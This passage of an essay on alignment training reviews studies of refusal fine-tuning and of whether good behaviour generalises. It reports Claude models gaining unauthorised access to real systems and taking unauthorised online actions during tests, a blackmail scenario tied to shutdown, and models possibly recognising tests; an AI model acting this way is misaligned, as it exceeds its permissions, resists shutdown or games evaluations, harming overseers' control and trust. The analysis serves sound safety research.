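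Kutasov and colleagues used the same principle in reverse. They trained on well-behaved answers preceded by a prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing, and this reduced misbehavior further. The prompt made good conduct less probable, so the model learned more from each good example.

### Refusals with reasoning added afterwards

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted models to refuse dangerous requests supportively, with a calming step and a referral to outside help. They wrote 14 example answers for five subjects, including suicide, drugs and violence, and matched them to 8,019 requests. Their student model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, normally reasons before it answers, so they had GPT-OSS-120B write a reasoning trace for each request, leading to the answer already chosen. They then trained the student on the traces and answers.

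They also tried describing the approach in a long system prompt, without training. The table shows percentages on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories, and on XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar wording.

| Model | Helped with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | Refused unsafe requests (XSTest) | Refused harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1 | 59.0 | 13.2 |
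| With the long prompt | 13.6 | 78.5 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.0 | 17.0 | 3.6 |

The fine-tuned model looks perfectly safe on SORRY-Bench, but on XSTest it refused fewer than a third as many unsafe requests as the original model. Barmina and colleagues conclude that it had learned to refuse only within the five subjects. This can't fully explain the difference, because SORRY-Bench also covers many other subjects. The two tests used different judge models, which may have classified the same supportive answer differently.

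The fine-tuned model's answers suggest that it learned a template. On held-out requests from the five subjects, it refused every time and nearly always suggested outside help, but its average relevance score fell from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5. It treated some factual questions as crises and some victims as if they were planning violence. The training data encouraged this because it paired each answer with hundreds of requests on average, so the model could lower its loss by recognising the subject and reproducing the matching answer. The reasoning traces were written to justify that answer, so the model saw no examples in which thinking about the details of a request led to a different one.

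### A changed disposition or a familiar prompt

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment rather than an experimental result, but Lindsey heads a research agenda at the company that published *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on examples close to the test, and their better methods improved results on a limited set of audits.

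Events later in 2026 support the more cautious view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic partly blames its own operational security, but it also cites motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is close to what the fictional tests were meant to detect. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every released model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on those tests. The incidents don't show that the methods failed to help, since nobody knows what the same models would have done without them.

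Researchers would have to vary the cues and the morally important facts separately to tell whether a model's disposition has changed or it is responding to familiar prompts. In the blackmail scenario, they could keep the affair and the shutdown but make contacting the executive harmless, or remove the drama and hide an equally serious wrong in a routine task about invoices. The model's behavior should change with the facts if its disposition has changed, and with the cues if it is responding to a familiar story. Giving the AI another name is a small test of this kind, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it. The PsychoSafe student did badly on another, XSTest's paired requests.

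Tests should also vary in how closely they resemble the training examples. If misbehavior rises steadily as the resemblance decreases, the model has probably learned something narrower than its developers intended. People who haven't seen the training data should write the less similar tests, and some of these tests should involve long sessions in which the temptation to misbehave arises from the task itself. Researchers could also train the model further on unrelated tasks that reward results, then check whether it still behaves well.

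Good behavior in a test may not be enough to show that a model's disposition has changed if the model can tell that it is being tested. Its written reasoning might reveal that it has noticed the test, but Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative and notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without it than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore also examines models' internal states. If the same internal considerations led to good conduct in both a familiar dilemma and an ordinary task, that would be better evidence of a changed disposition than a low misconduct score on either.
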